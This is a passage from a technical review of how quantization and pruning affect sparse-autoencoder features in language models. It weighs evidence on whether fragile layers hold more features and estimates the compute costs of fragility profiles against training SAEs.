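The survival rates also leave out the rarest features, including those for very unusual topics. Duan counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excluded 56% of Gemma's dictionary and 83% of Pythia's.

### Strong signals survive

Duan predicted which features would survive compression to 6 bits from statistics of the uncompressed model alone, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on the test text. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

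Duan explains this as a contest between signal and rounding error, and a simple model shows how it could work. Suppose a feature has strength *a* on a share *f* of tokens and is zero elsewhere, and that compression adds a random error of typical size σ whenever it is active. The correlation between the original and compressed activations is then

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{(1-f)\,a^2}{(1-f)\,a^2+\sigma^2}}$$

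For a rare feature, *c* exceeds 0.9 if the feature is at least 2.1 times as strong as the error. The formula doesn't include the number of other features in the layer, but crowding could still lower *c* by making features weaker or errors larger.

Frequency has a small effect of its own. A feature active on half of all tokens must be 2.9 times as strong as the error to survive, because it varies less from token to token. A feature active on 10% of tokens must be only 2.2 times as strong, so the effect is negligible for most features. But it may contribute to Duan's finding that the most frequent features survived less often. That finding agrees with the pruning study without relying on a shared seed.

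In Duan's regression, rarer features also had an advantage after controlling for the other statistics, but this may reflect signal strength. One of those statistics was a feature's mean activation over all tokens, so if two features have the same mean and one fires half as often, it must be twice as strong when it fires. The size of each coefficient is not very informative either, because one predictor, concentration, is the peak divided by the mean. After taking logarithms, it adds no information beyond those two predictors.

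### Rounding and pruning damage the same features

Duan then pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit version, which required 16–18% sparsity. The rankings of features by damage were almost identical under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in both models. In Gemma, 48.7% of features failed to survive rounding and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. The Jaccard overlap between these two sets (the number of features in both divided by the number in either) was 0.79. Sets of those sizes would have an overlap of about 0.37 if they were unrelated and 0.79 at most, so practically every feature that rounding degraded was also degraded by pruning.

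This agreement is good evidence that, for two simple compression methods, the ranking doesn't depend on the details of either one. RTN and magnitude pruning both change small weights without using the model's inputs, so GPTQ or Wanda, which use them, might produce a different ranking. The agreement might also have little to do with the weights. If weak features lose their correlation under any kind of noise, every method that spreads errors through the model will rank features the same way. Researchers could check this by adding random noise directly to the original model's activations. If the ranking stayed the same, it would reflect how strongly the SAE detects each feature rather than how the model stores it.

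### Perturbation energy

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, offer a theory of how much pruning can harm a fixed SAE. If pruning changes a weight matrix by Δ*W*, an input *x* shifts the matrix's output by Δ*Wx*. The average squared size of this shift is the perturbation energy:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

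The matrix Σ records how large the inputs are and how they vary together, so the energy is higher when a removed weight's input is usually large. In the row of four weights from the Wanda example, magnitude pruning removes 0.04, whose input norm is 50, and 0.11, whose input norm is 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the energy is proportional to 0.04² × 50² + 0.11², or about 4.01. Wanda removes −0.20 and 0.11 instead, which gives about 0.05.

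The theory then limits the SAE's error. If pruning moves an activation by some distance, the SAE's target moves by the same distance, and its output moves by at most *L* times as much, where *L* depends on the SAE. With an average squared error of *E*₀ before pruning, the error afterwards is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{E_0}+(1+L)\,\varepsilon\big)^2$$

For *E*₀ = 1, *L* = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 4, so the error could at worst quadruple.

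This helps explain why activation-aware pruning degrades SAEs less than magnitude pruning does. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ, Wanda uses its diagonal and SparseGPT uses all of it. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity, the measured energy was 47.1 for magnitude pruning, 21.2 for Wanda and 20.7 for SparseGPT. But Wanda preserved the SAE's reconstructions slightly better than SparseGPT despite its higher energy, so energy isn't the only factor.

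The proof also assumes that a small shift in the input can cause only a proportionally small shift in the SAE's output. Gemma's public SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until it reaches a threshold and then lets the full value through. A tiny shift across the threshold can change the output by a fixed amount, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Even where the guarantee applies, it limits the total error but doesn't identify which features compression damages.

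Gupte and colleagues pruned all of Gemma-2-2B and examined all 26 layers. They describe the middle layers as the most vulnerable, based on an average over eight measures and three pruning methods. The results for magnitude pruning alone are more mixed. The SCR score in the last column measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, by zeroing a few SAE features.

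| Layers | Perturbation energy | Fall in explained variance | Fall in SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 57.4 | 5.6 points | 34% |
| 9–17 | 47.1 | 9.8 points | 57% |
| 18–25 | 53.7 | 11.4 points | 18% |

The middle layers had the lowest energy, but compression damaged them more than the early layers on both measures. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors that the middle layers inherit from earlier ones. But the late layers inherit even more errors, and their SCR score held up better, which inherited errors alone can't explain. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for the pattern.

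They also tried to reduce the inherited errors by pruning the early layers less. Sparsity started at 20%, rose to 60% by the middle of the model and stayed there. At the same average sparsity of 50%, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. The model did better even though the middle layers, where the SAEs had degraded most, received some of the heaviest pruning, so the layer where damage appears can be different from the layer that needs protection.

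### Reusing an SAE on a compressed model

If compression left a model's features intact, an SAE trained on the original model should work about as well on the compressed model as an SAE trained on that model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B after removing half the weights with Wanda. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. For the attention output, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%.

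The gap was larger for the MLP output, at 63.1% and 75.0%, but that comparison may not be fair because the test conditions seem to have differed. The model's loss without any SAE was 5.06 in the test of the original SAE and 3.13 in the test of the retrained one.

Better reconstruction didn't always mean more useful features. On a test of whether researchers can change one fact about a city or person without changing others, the original SAE scored higher than the retrained one in all six MLP comparisons. Removing a quarter of the original SAE's own weights also did little harm. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary for pruned models and leave quantized models to future work.

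Explained variance can stay high even when a model has stopped working. Borobia and colleagues found that a public SAE on Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning and only 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, even though perplexity had risen to 34,020. One possible reason is that a few very large activations make up most of the variance and survive pruning. The researchers' own SAEs, trained after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, left 36.7% unexplained in the intact model. Good reconstruction after pruning is therefore weak evidence that individual features are intact.

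### Popular facts and rare words

Tests of compressed models' knowledge give mixed support to the idea that frequent features are more vulnerable. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested the compressed models on questions about popular and obscure entities. Mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization, preserved similar shares of the models' knowledge about each group. Under heavier compression, the models tended to lose a larger share of their knowledge about popular entities than about obscure ones, although they still answered questions about popular entities more accurately.

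Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found the opposite for words. They asked small quantized models to define 429 rare words and 100 common ones. At about 2.6 bits per weight, all eight models under 2 billion parameters lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and the difference was significant in six. One model defined "dirge" correctly at full precision. After quantization it could no longer define the word but still used it in sentences, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe".

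These results don't necessarily conflict with the SAE studies, because a rare word isn't the same as a rare feature. Defining "dirge" requires the model to correctly combine fairly common features, such as those for music and mourning. If a definition needs ten features and each independently works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. This explanation would fit Singh and colleagues' view that a model composes a definition from many associations instead of looking up a stored one. But their experiments tested definitions and sentences, not individual features.

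### From vulnerable features to dense layers

Both feature-survival studies compressed the whole model and read its features at a single point, so the damage they measured includes errors from every earlier layer. Duan repeated the Pythia test at a second layer. At 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 and 62.4% at layer 4. Layer 2 had slightly more active features (6,139 against 5,686), though the counts are only roughly comparable because the two layers had separate SAEs. The extra rounded blocks before layer 4 are a more obvious explanation for its greater damage than its number of features.

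Strong signals could also make a dense layer look robust to compression. If one layer has 20,000 strong features and another has 5,000, half of them barely stronger than the rounding error, the first might lose almost none and the second 2,500, even though the first is four times as dense.

Neither study measured how much the features overlap. Researchers could do this by applying the toy network's capacity formula to the directions in an SAE, then check whether features that overlap more survive less often than others of equal strength and frequency. For Gemma, activation statistics already predict survival with an AUC of 0.97, so overlap could improve the prediction only slightly. Overlap could still be part of the cause if features that overlap more tend to have weaker signals. To connect overlap to a sensitivity profile, researchers would also have to compress one layer at a time and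 read the features directly after that layer.

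## Do fragile layers hold more features?

No published study seems to have compared a language model's fragility with its feature density layer by layer. Researchers have measured the two separately, sometimes in the same model or a closely related one. The results roughly match in the first few layers but not in the middle or final layers.

### Superposition in the early layers

The evidence that early layers are especially crowded goes back to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). They searched seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. To find them, they used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few of a layer's neurons.

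In early layers, many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant"). These phrases share no words, so the overlap isn't caused by ambiguous words, which inflate polysemanticity scores in early layers. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from almost everything else, as expected under superposition.

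Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text. Silencing one French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the loss on French by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. A neuron can therefore matter a lot while apparently representing only one feature, although the researchers couldn't rule out rare additional features.

The claim that early layers use more superposition rests on weight statistics. In toy models, neurons that take part in superposition have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which suppress weak interference. In the Pythia models, this combination appeared mostly in the first quarter of the layers. The measure doesn't transfer to Llama 3 or Qwen3, whose MLPs have no biases. It could also correlate with fragility regardless of superposition, because larger weights lead to larger rounding steps.

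Newer evidence comes from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, these features accounted for almost none of the feature activations in early layers but more than half by the middle of the model.

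Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful as features. But the share in early layers also depended on how the transcoder was initialised and trained. Even if they are right, early layers don't necessarily have more features.

### What the SAE suites can measure

Training choices largely determine the numbers of active and live features in an SAE, which limits what these counts can show about feature density across layers. This limitation applies to two collections of SAEs that cover every layer of a model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) presents more than 400 SAEs, mostly trained on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) presents 256 trained on Llama-3.1-8B.

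Llama Scope's SAEs have about 50 active features per token in every layer because He and colleagues chose that number. They also treated about 10% inactive features as a sign of successful training. A dictionary of 32,768 entries meeting this target would have about 29,500 live features, or 7.2 per dimension, in any layer. In Gemma Scope, the number of active features depends on the strength of a penalty, and Lieberum and colleagues released several versions for each layer.

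Reconstruction error is more informative, because a layer with more active features should be harder to rebuild from 50 features. But the formula used by He and colleagues divides the squared error by the squared length of the whole activation, including any part that is the same for every token. A layer with a large constant part would therefore look easy to rebuild even if it had many active features. For example, if the squared length is 100, of which 90 is constant, and the squared error is 4, the formula counts 96% of the activation as explained, but the SAE has captured only 60% of what varies between tokens.

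*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that Llama Scope also has only one sparsity level and two dictionary sizes per layer, so researchers can't use it to see how quickly each layer's error falls as more features become active. Bereska and colleagues' effective counts avoid some of these problems, but they come from Pythia-70M, whose six layers are too few for a useful profile.

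Where researchers read the activations also matters. In Gemma Scope, SAEs for the residual stream and for individual blocks' outputs had roughly comparable relative errors, but errors in the residual stream raised the loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the stream carries everything the earlier layers have written, while one block's output is a small part of it. Feature density in the residual stream is therefore a poor match for the fragility of a single block's weights.

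### The middle layers of Qwen3-8B

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method in which training determines how many active features each layer gets. They applied a cross-layer transcoder to Qwen3-8B-Base, in which a feature found at one layer can help rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder allows 360 active features per token across the model's 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. They excluded tokens with extreme activations, almost all of them at the start of a text, so massive activations are unlikely to distort the results.

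With exactly ten active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last layer. The middle layers did worse than the early ones even though they could use more features. Layer 17 could use 170, compared with only layer 1's own ten.

When the 360 features could go to any layer, most of layers 10–22 received 12–14 each, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. The last layer received 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8 although its output was easy to rebuild, probably because its features could also contribute to all later layers. Another version also peaked in layer 16. It used a penalty from Gemma Scope 2 (2025) that pulls the total towards a target without fixing each layer's share.

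This is a useful depth profile for a fairly large model, but it measures only the features active on each token. Fourteen active features could come from a total of a thousand or a hundred thousand, which would give very different densities. A high error could also mean that an MLP's output doesn't break down neatly into a few features.

The evidence for Mamba models is weaker. Roy and colleagues have withdrawn their polysemanticity gradient. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike at layer 20 of Mamba-130M, but in a measure of how the model uses its parameters, not in a feature count.

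### Feature profiles beside fragility profiles

*QuBLAST* (2026) finds that blocks 0 to 2 are among the most sensitive at very low precision in every model it covers, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. *SliderQuant* (2026) reports that compressing the first or last layer of Llama 3 8B to 4 bits raises perplexity the most. *RateQuant* (2026) measures the fragility of a different part of Qwen3-8B, the key–value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens.

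| Model | Feature measurement | Most fragile | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Active features peak in layer 16, with many in layer 3 (Zhuo and colleagues) | First three layers (*QuBLAST*) | Base model versus Qwen3-8B; MLP outputs versus whole blocks |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP outputs hardest to rebuild in layers 15–19 (Zhuo and colleagues) | Layers 1–6 and 30–36 (*RateQuant*) | Base model versus Qwen3-8B; MLP outputs versus keys and values |
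| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | Active features set to about 50 in every layer of 3.1 (He and colleagues) | First and last layers of 3 (*SliderQuant*) | No usable density profile; version 3.1 versus version 3 |

The Qwen comparison is mild evidence against the proposal, because the layers with the most active features are not the most fragile ones. The mismatches prevent a firmer conclusion. The name Qwen3-8B usually refers to a version trained further after the base model, and that training may have changed both profiles. The cache comparison is even weaker evidence, because keys and values belong to attention and Zhuo and colleagues studied only the MLPs.

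The last layer is also hard to fit into the proposal. It is among the most fragile in Llama 3 8B, but none of the feature studies suggests that last layers hold more features. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the last layer's MLP output was the easiest to reconstruct. The proposal fits reasonably well only in the early layers, and even there the best evidence of superposition comes from Pythia, while the fragility profiles come from Llama and Qwen.

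A different fragility score could reverse the result. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues' score rises with depth in Mistral-7B-v0.1, while *QuBLAST* finds the first blocks of the same model among the most sensitive. *Q-PACE* (2026) reports that two scores also disagree for models in training. Its own score is generally higher in later blocks, while a score called SNIP is higher in earlier ones. If feature density fell with depth, it could correlate positively with one score and negatively with the other.

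### Why an early match would be weak evidence

Even a perfect match in the early layers would do little to support the proposal, because crowding and the amplification of early errors both predict that those layers will be fragile. Harma and colleagues also observed this amplification in Llama-2-7B.

Amplification alone can also produce a very high correlation. In the earlier example of a 32-block model, each block enlarges an error by 5%. Suppose the blocks are otherwise equally easy to damage, and the number of features happens to decrease linearly from the first block to the last. The number of features would then correlate with squared output error at about 0.93, even though the features played no part in the damage.

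The usual significance test doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the layers are independent observations. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so each one adds less new information. A common approximation for the effective number of independent layers is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where *n* is the actual number and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between neighbouring layers in the two profiles. If both are 0.8, 32 layers are worth about seven independent ones. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level then rises from 0.35 to about 0.75.

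Zhuo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the number of active features a layer received and its error when every layer had ten active features. The two are linked because training gives more features to layers where they reduce the error most. But the figure covers only layers 5–27, and the relation is weaker outside that range. If neighbouring layers correlated at 0.8, those 23 layers would give only about as much information as five independent ones, and a correlation of 0.85 would fall just short of significance. A study of fragility and features should therefore choose its range of layers before looking at the results.

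### Separating features from position

The simplest control is a partial correlation, which measures how fragility *F* and feature density *D* vary together once their trends with depth *P* have been removed:

$$r_{FD\cdot P}=\frac{r_{FD}-r_{FP}\,r_{DP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FP}^2)(1-r_{DP}^2)}}$$

Suppose fragility and feature density correlate at 0.7, but fragility correlates with depth at −0.9 and density with depth at −0.8. The partial correlation between fragility and density, controlling for depth, is about −0.08, so depth accounts for the whole correlation.

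In Llama 3 8B, the layers at both ends are fragile, so the control for depth should allow for a curve rather than only a straight line. Another option is to compare each layer with its neighbours. If crowding matters, a layer with more features than the layers on either side should usually be more fragile than they are. This removes most smooth trends, but measurement noise can easily hide small differences between neighbours. Both controls can also remove a real effect. If early layers are fragile partly because they are crowded, and crowding declines smoothly with depth, removing the trend also removes that part of the link.

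Comparing models with different fragility profiles would avoid some of this problem. Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B are one such pair, since Harma and colleagues' profiles of them peak in different places. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) reports that even within the Llama family, keeping the first layers at 8 bits helped most in the smaller models, while protecting the middle layers was usually better in the largest.

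If crowding drives fragility, feature density should peak early in Llama-3-8B and in the middle of Qwen1.5-7B. Amplification alone gives no reason to expect that difference. To test the prediction, researchers would need to train SAEs with identical settings on every layer of both models, preferably with several random seeds. More models would be better, since two could fit the prediction by chance, but adding only models that are fragile in their early layers would help little.

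Researchers can also keep a layer's position and rounded weights the same by testing one model on different texts. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) describes a test that rounds one layer at a time to 3 bits and records the damage separately for Wikipedia text, maths problems and science questions. If a layer ranks as more fragile on maths than on Wikipedia, researchers could check whether it also has more active features on maths. Amplification may differ somewhat between texts, so they would still need to measure how much a random error of the same size at that layer harms performance on each task.

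## Would a fragility profile save interpretability researchers effort?

Even if fragile layers do hold more features, a profile is only worth making if it costs less than the analysis it replaces. For layers, it does. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the compute needed to train SAEs on every layer of a model as

$$C = 2ND + 6PD$$

where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *P* is the number of weights in the dictionaries and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the cost of running the model to collect activations, and the second is the cost of training the dictionaries. A profile has no dictionaries, so each of its runs costs only 2*N* per token. The table compares the two for a model with 7.6 billion weights in 28 layers. It assumes 380 million tokens for the SAEs and, for each profile run, 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, a common size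 for calibration data.

| Task | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Profile by block, 29 runs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Profile by weight matrix, 197 runs | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| SAEs on every layer, 8,000 features each | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| SAEs on every layer, 32,000 features each | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Researchers might use the profile to choose seven of the 28 layers and train SAEs only on those. If one of the seven is near the end, they still have to run almost the whole model to collect activations, so they save compute only by training fewer dictionaries. That saves about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations with the small dictionaries and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ with the large ones. Either saving is several times the compute needed to produce the profile.

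Silencing each of Llama-3-8B's MLP neurons in turn on the same text, however, would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 90 times as many as the larger set of SAEs. A full neuron profile would therefore have to rely on estimates that need less compute, such as Wanda scores or gradients.

### What the analysis really costs

Training is often not the largest part of the work. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five sets of transcoders covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on one H200 GPU, or 28 hours per set. Their runs and parameter sweeps on a single layer of that model took about 300 hours. One evaluation also needed 50,000 to 80,000 calls to a language model judge. Restricting the work to a few fragile layers would save little of this effort, since researchers would still have to tune and check the method.

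Other published figures vary with the method and the size of the model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports cross-layer transcoder training times that amount to about 41 GPU-hours for GPT-2 and 141 for Llama-3.2-1B. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives about 800 GPU-hours for its transcoders, including debugging. The largest figures are from Google DeepMind (2024), which used the equivalent of about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute on the first Gemma Scope suite. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers five Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion dictionary weights.

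Anyone can now download those SAEs, so a profile of Gemma 3 could save researchers time only in analysing them. A profile might also help developers decide where to train the largest SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with up to 256,000 entries at every layer, but SAEs with a million entries at only four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. A fragility profile would have to improve on this simple depth rule, which requires no measurements.

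Profiles are less suited to finding circuits, the sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, then graphs how features influence one another on each prompt. If researchers left out the sturdy layers, the graph would have gaps. Other advances are also reducing the computation needed to find circuits. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) call methods that intervene on SAE features computationally prohibitive. Their alternative, based on sparse linear regression, was about as accurate on benchmark circuits and used a fraction of the computation.

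Anyone making a profile also needs the model's weights. This is rarely an extra burden for people who train SAEs, because they need the model's activations anyway. But researchers who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't profile it.

### What a weak predictor buys

Suppose that fragility and polysemanticity correlate at 0.3 across neurons, and that both scores roughly follow a bell curve. The most fragile tenth of neurons then lie, on average, 1.755 standard deviations above the mean in fragility. Their average polysemanticity is

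$$0.3 \times 1.755 \approx 0.53$$

standard deviations above the mean. This is a noticeable difference between groups, but individual neurons would vary widely around it.

Suppose researchers want to find the 1,000 most polysemantic neurons out of 10,000. They should find about 100 of them by examining 1,000 neurons at random, and about 216 by examining the 1,000 most fragile. Searching by fragility would more than double the yield, but it would still miss 78% of the neurons they wanted.

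The same correlation is less useful for choosing layers because a model has so few of them. The three most fragile layers in a 32-layer model would have an expected density about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, but an average of three layers is noisy, so there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that their average density was no higher than a typical layer's.

### Crowded parts and relevant parts

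It's also unclear whether researchers should look for the most polysemantic neurons. Someone who studies neurons directly might prefer to avoid them, because each takes longer to explain. As with layers, they also may not be involved in the behaviour under study.

A profile made on general text may contain no information about the relevant parts. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has about a 77% chance of not firing in a calibration sample of 262,144 tokens, and if it doesn't fire, damaging it adds nothing to the measured loss. The very high agreement between profiles of GPT-2 on Wikipedia and on web pages doesn't solve this problem, because both are general text.

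Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, provide some evidence of how much the text matters. Their method, TaCQ, keeps about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest with GPTQ. It chooses the weights to keep by the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\cdot\left|Q(W_{ij})-W_{ij}\right|$$

where *Q*(*W*) is the rounded weight. The gradient comes from text that the researchers choose. They compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct using three different kinds of text and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the humanities, on which the original model scored 63.4% and guessing would give about 25%.

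| Text used for compression | TaCQ, about 2 bits | TaCQ, about 3 bits | GPTQ alone, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 48.0% | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Science and mathematics questions | 37.6% | 59.9% | 44.9% |
| Wikipedia | 31.2% | 56.5% | 41.7% |

At 2 bits, choosing weights with Wikipedia text left the model only slightly better than guessing. But the text also affects how GPTQ rounds the weights that TaCQ doesn't keep. GPTQ alone, which protects no weights, gained 9.5 points at 3 bits from using humanities questions. Some of TaCQ's gain must therefore come from better rounding rather than a better choice of weights. The choice of text matters much less at higher precision. On school mathematics problems, GPTQ scored 52.0% with text from the task and 17.5% with general web text at 3 bits, but 65.0% and 62.6% at 4 bits.

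### Pruning for one behaviour

Task-specific pruning addresses the problem of relevance directly. Researchers measure damage only on examples of one behaviour and remove the parts of the model that the behaviour doesn't depend on. The result amounts to a sensitivity profile measured on much narrower text.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how cleanly pruning neurons separates one ability from another. They trained small networks to report whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. Each network learned two unrelated groups of such tasks. They silenced each neuron, recorded the change in loss on one group's combined task and removed the neurons with the smallest effect. They then trained the network briefly on that task to repair the damage.

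After aggressive pruning for one group, some ability on the other could often still be recovered, which should not have happened if the two used separate neurons. The result varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks pruning did remove the other task. Extra training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero made the separation much cleaner. The neurons that one task needs can therefore also serve another, so a researcher who prunes for one behaviour may still be left with polysemantic neurons.

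Results from a language model are also discouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B for predicting Python code, using gradients to estimate which neurons mattered least. After a moderate amount of further training, the pruned model did no better than one with random neurons removed. This is weaker evidence against using such scores to study the original model, because further training can move an ability to new neurons. A ranking could therefore be accurate before pruning and still make no difference after the further training.

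Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided some of this entanglement in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

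One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The prediction was correct, which is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

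Each circuit took roughly a researcher-day to interpret, even after pruning and on tasks chosen for their simplicity. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest studying a narrow set of important behaviours instead, such as deception or refusal. That would reduce the work, but researchers would start by choosing a behaviour rather than a part of the model, as they would with a fragility profile.

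### From interpretability to compression

Several researchers have used interpretability tools to guide compression. If the features a part of the model represents determined how much precision that part needs, these tools should help.

The 2026 experiment that used linear probes to allocate bits seems to be a success of this kind. It covered four BERT-type models and Qwen2.5-3B, with one random seed. The probes detected parts of speech, names and short phrases, and each of these had a layer where its probe worked best. Rounding that layer or one just before it did the most damage, and rounding any later layer did no damage.

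The lack of damage from compressing later layers follows from the experiment's design. The experiment measured each property at its best layer, and rounding a later layer can't change an earlier activation. In Qwen2.5-3B, the best layers were 4, 8 and 11 out of 36, which leaves 32, 28 and 25 later layers. These counts match the 25 to 32 layers reported as free to compress. If the tests on new datasets also read the answer at the best layer, much of the advantage over giving every layer equal bits could come from saving bits on layers that couldn't affect the score. The damage just before the best layer is more informative, but it may show only that a property depends on the layers that compute it.

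TaCQ's success is more convincing. A model compressed to about 2 bits with TaCQ scored 36.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 20.1% for the strongest rival method and 73.5% for the original model. Xiao and colleagues adapted TaCQ from attribution patching, which finds circuits by multiplying the change in an internal value by its gradient. This estimates how much a behaviour depends on a part of the model, not how many features that part represents. TaCQ's success therefore supports the undisputed link between fragility and importance.

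Gupte and colleagues used SAE damage as a reason to prune early layers more lightly, which lowered Gemma-2-2B's perplexity. They did not compare their schedule with OWL, an earlier method that sets each layer's sparsity from its activation outliers. They may not have needed the SAEs to find a schedule that good.

The published experiment closest to a direct test is in *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta predicted that attention heads with richer features would be more vulnerable to pruning, and trained a separate SAE on each of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads. Gupta's "capability density" combines three quantities: the share of dictionary entries that fire reasonably often, how evenly they fire, and how much the active entries overlap between different kinds of text. Gupta then silenced each head and recorded the rise in perplexity.

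The correlation between density and damage was −0.066, not significantly different from zero. Density was also unrelated to the heads' Wanda scores, with a rank correlation of −0.054. When Gupta removed half of the heads' output weights, perplexity was 27.87 with more protection for denser heads, 27.86 with less protection for them, and 27.57 with all heads treated equally.

Gupta treats the lack of correlation with Wanda as evidence that density is a new and useful signal. But random density scores would also be uncorrelated with Wanda, and would make the guided and reversed schemes perform equally well. The SAEs were trained on only 65,536 tokens, repeated five times, so their features may be mostly noise. The third part of the density score is also questionable, because a head that used the same few features on every text would get the highest possible score on it.

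Still, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between these measures runs from about −0.17 to 0.03, which excludes 0.3. Noise could shrink a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.03 if the density score had a reliability of about 0.02, assuming 0.7 for the damage score. That's possible with SAEs this poor, so the result is mild evidence against the proposal for attention heads and little evidence about MLP neurons.

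### Cheaper guides

A fragility profile also has to compete with other ways of choosing where to look.

| Guide | Approximate cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | Uses no information about the model |
| Activation statistics | One run | Depend on the text |
| Gradient attribution | One run with a backward pass | Measures importance, not crowding |
| Linear probes | One run and a small classifier per layer | Find only properties that researchers can label |
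| Layer profile | 29 to 197 runs | Mixes features with position and outliers |

Activation statistics are probably the strongest alternative to a fragility profile. They already predict very well which SAE features survive rounding, and the Wasserstein distance, which identifies fragile neurons, is an activation statistic. One run produces them for every neuron in the model.

Gradient attribution takes almost as little compute as a fragility profile and can be aimed at a particular behaviour. Capturing the gradients for TaCQ took about 2.8 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Xiao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the TaCQ score by using each to choose which weights to preserve in 2-bit compression. Accuracy on a broad set of questions was 33.0% with weight size alone and 42.7% with the size of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the rounding error gave 47.8%, multiplying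 it by the weight gave 47.9%, and multiplying all three together gave 49.2%. Including the rounding error improved on the gradient and weight by only 1.3 points. Since the gain was this small even when the purpose was to predict damage from rounding, interpretability researchers would have less reason to include it.

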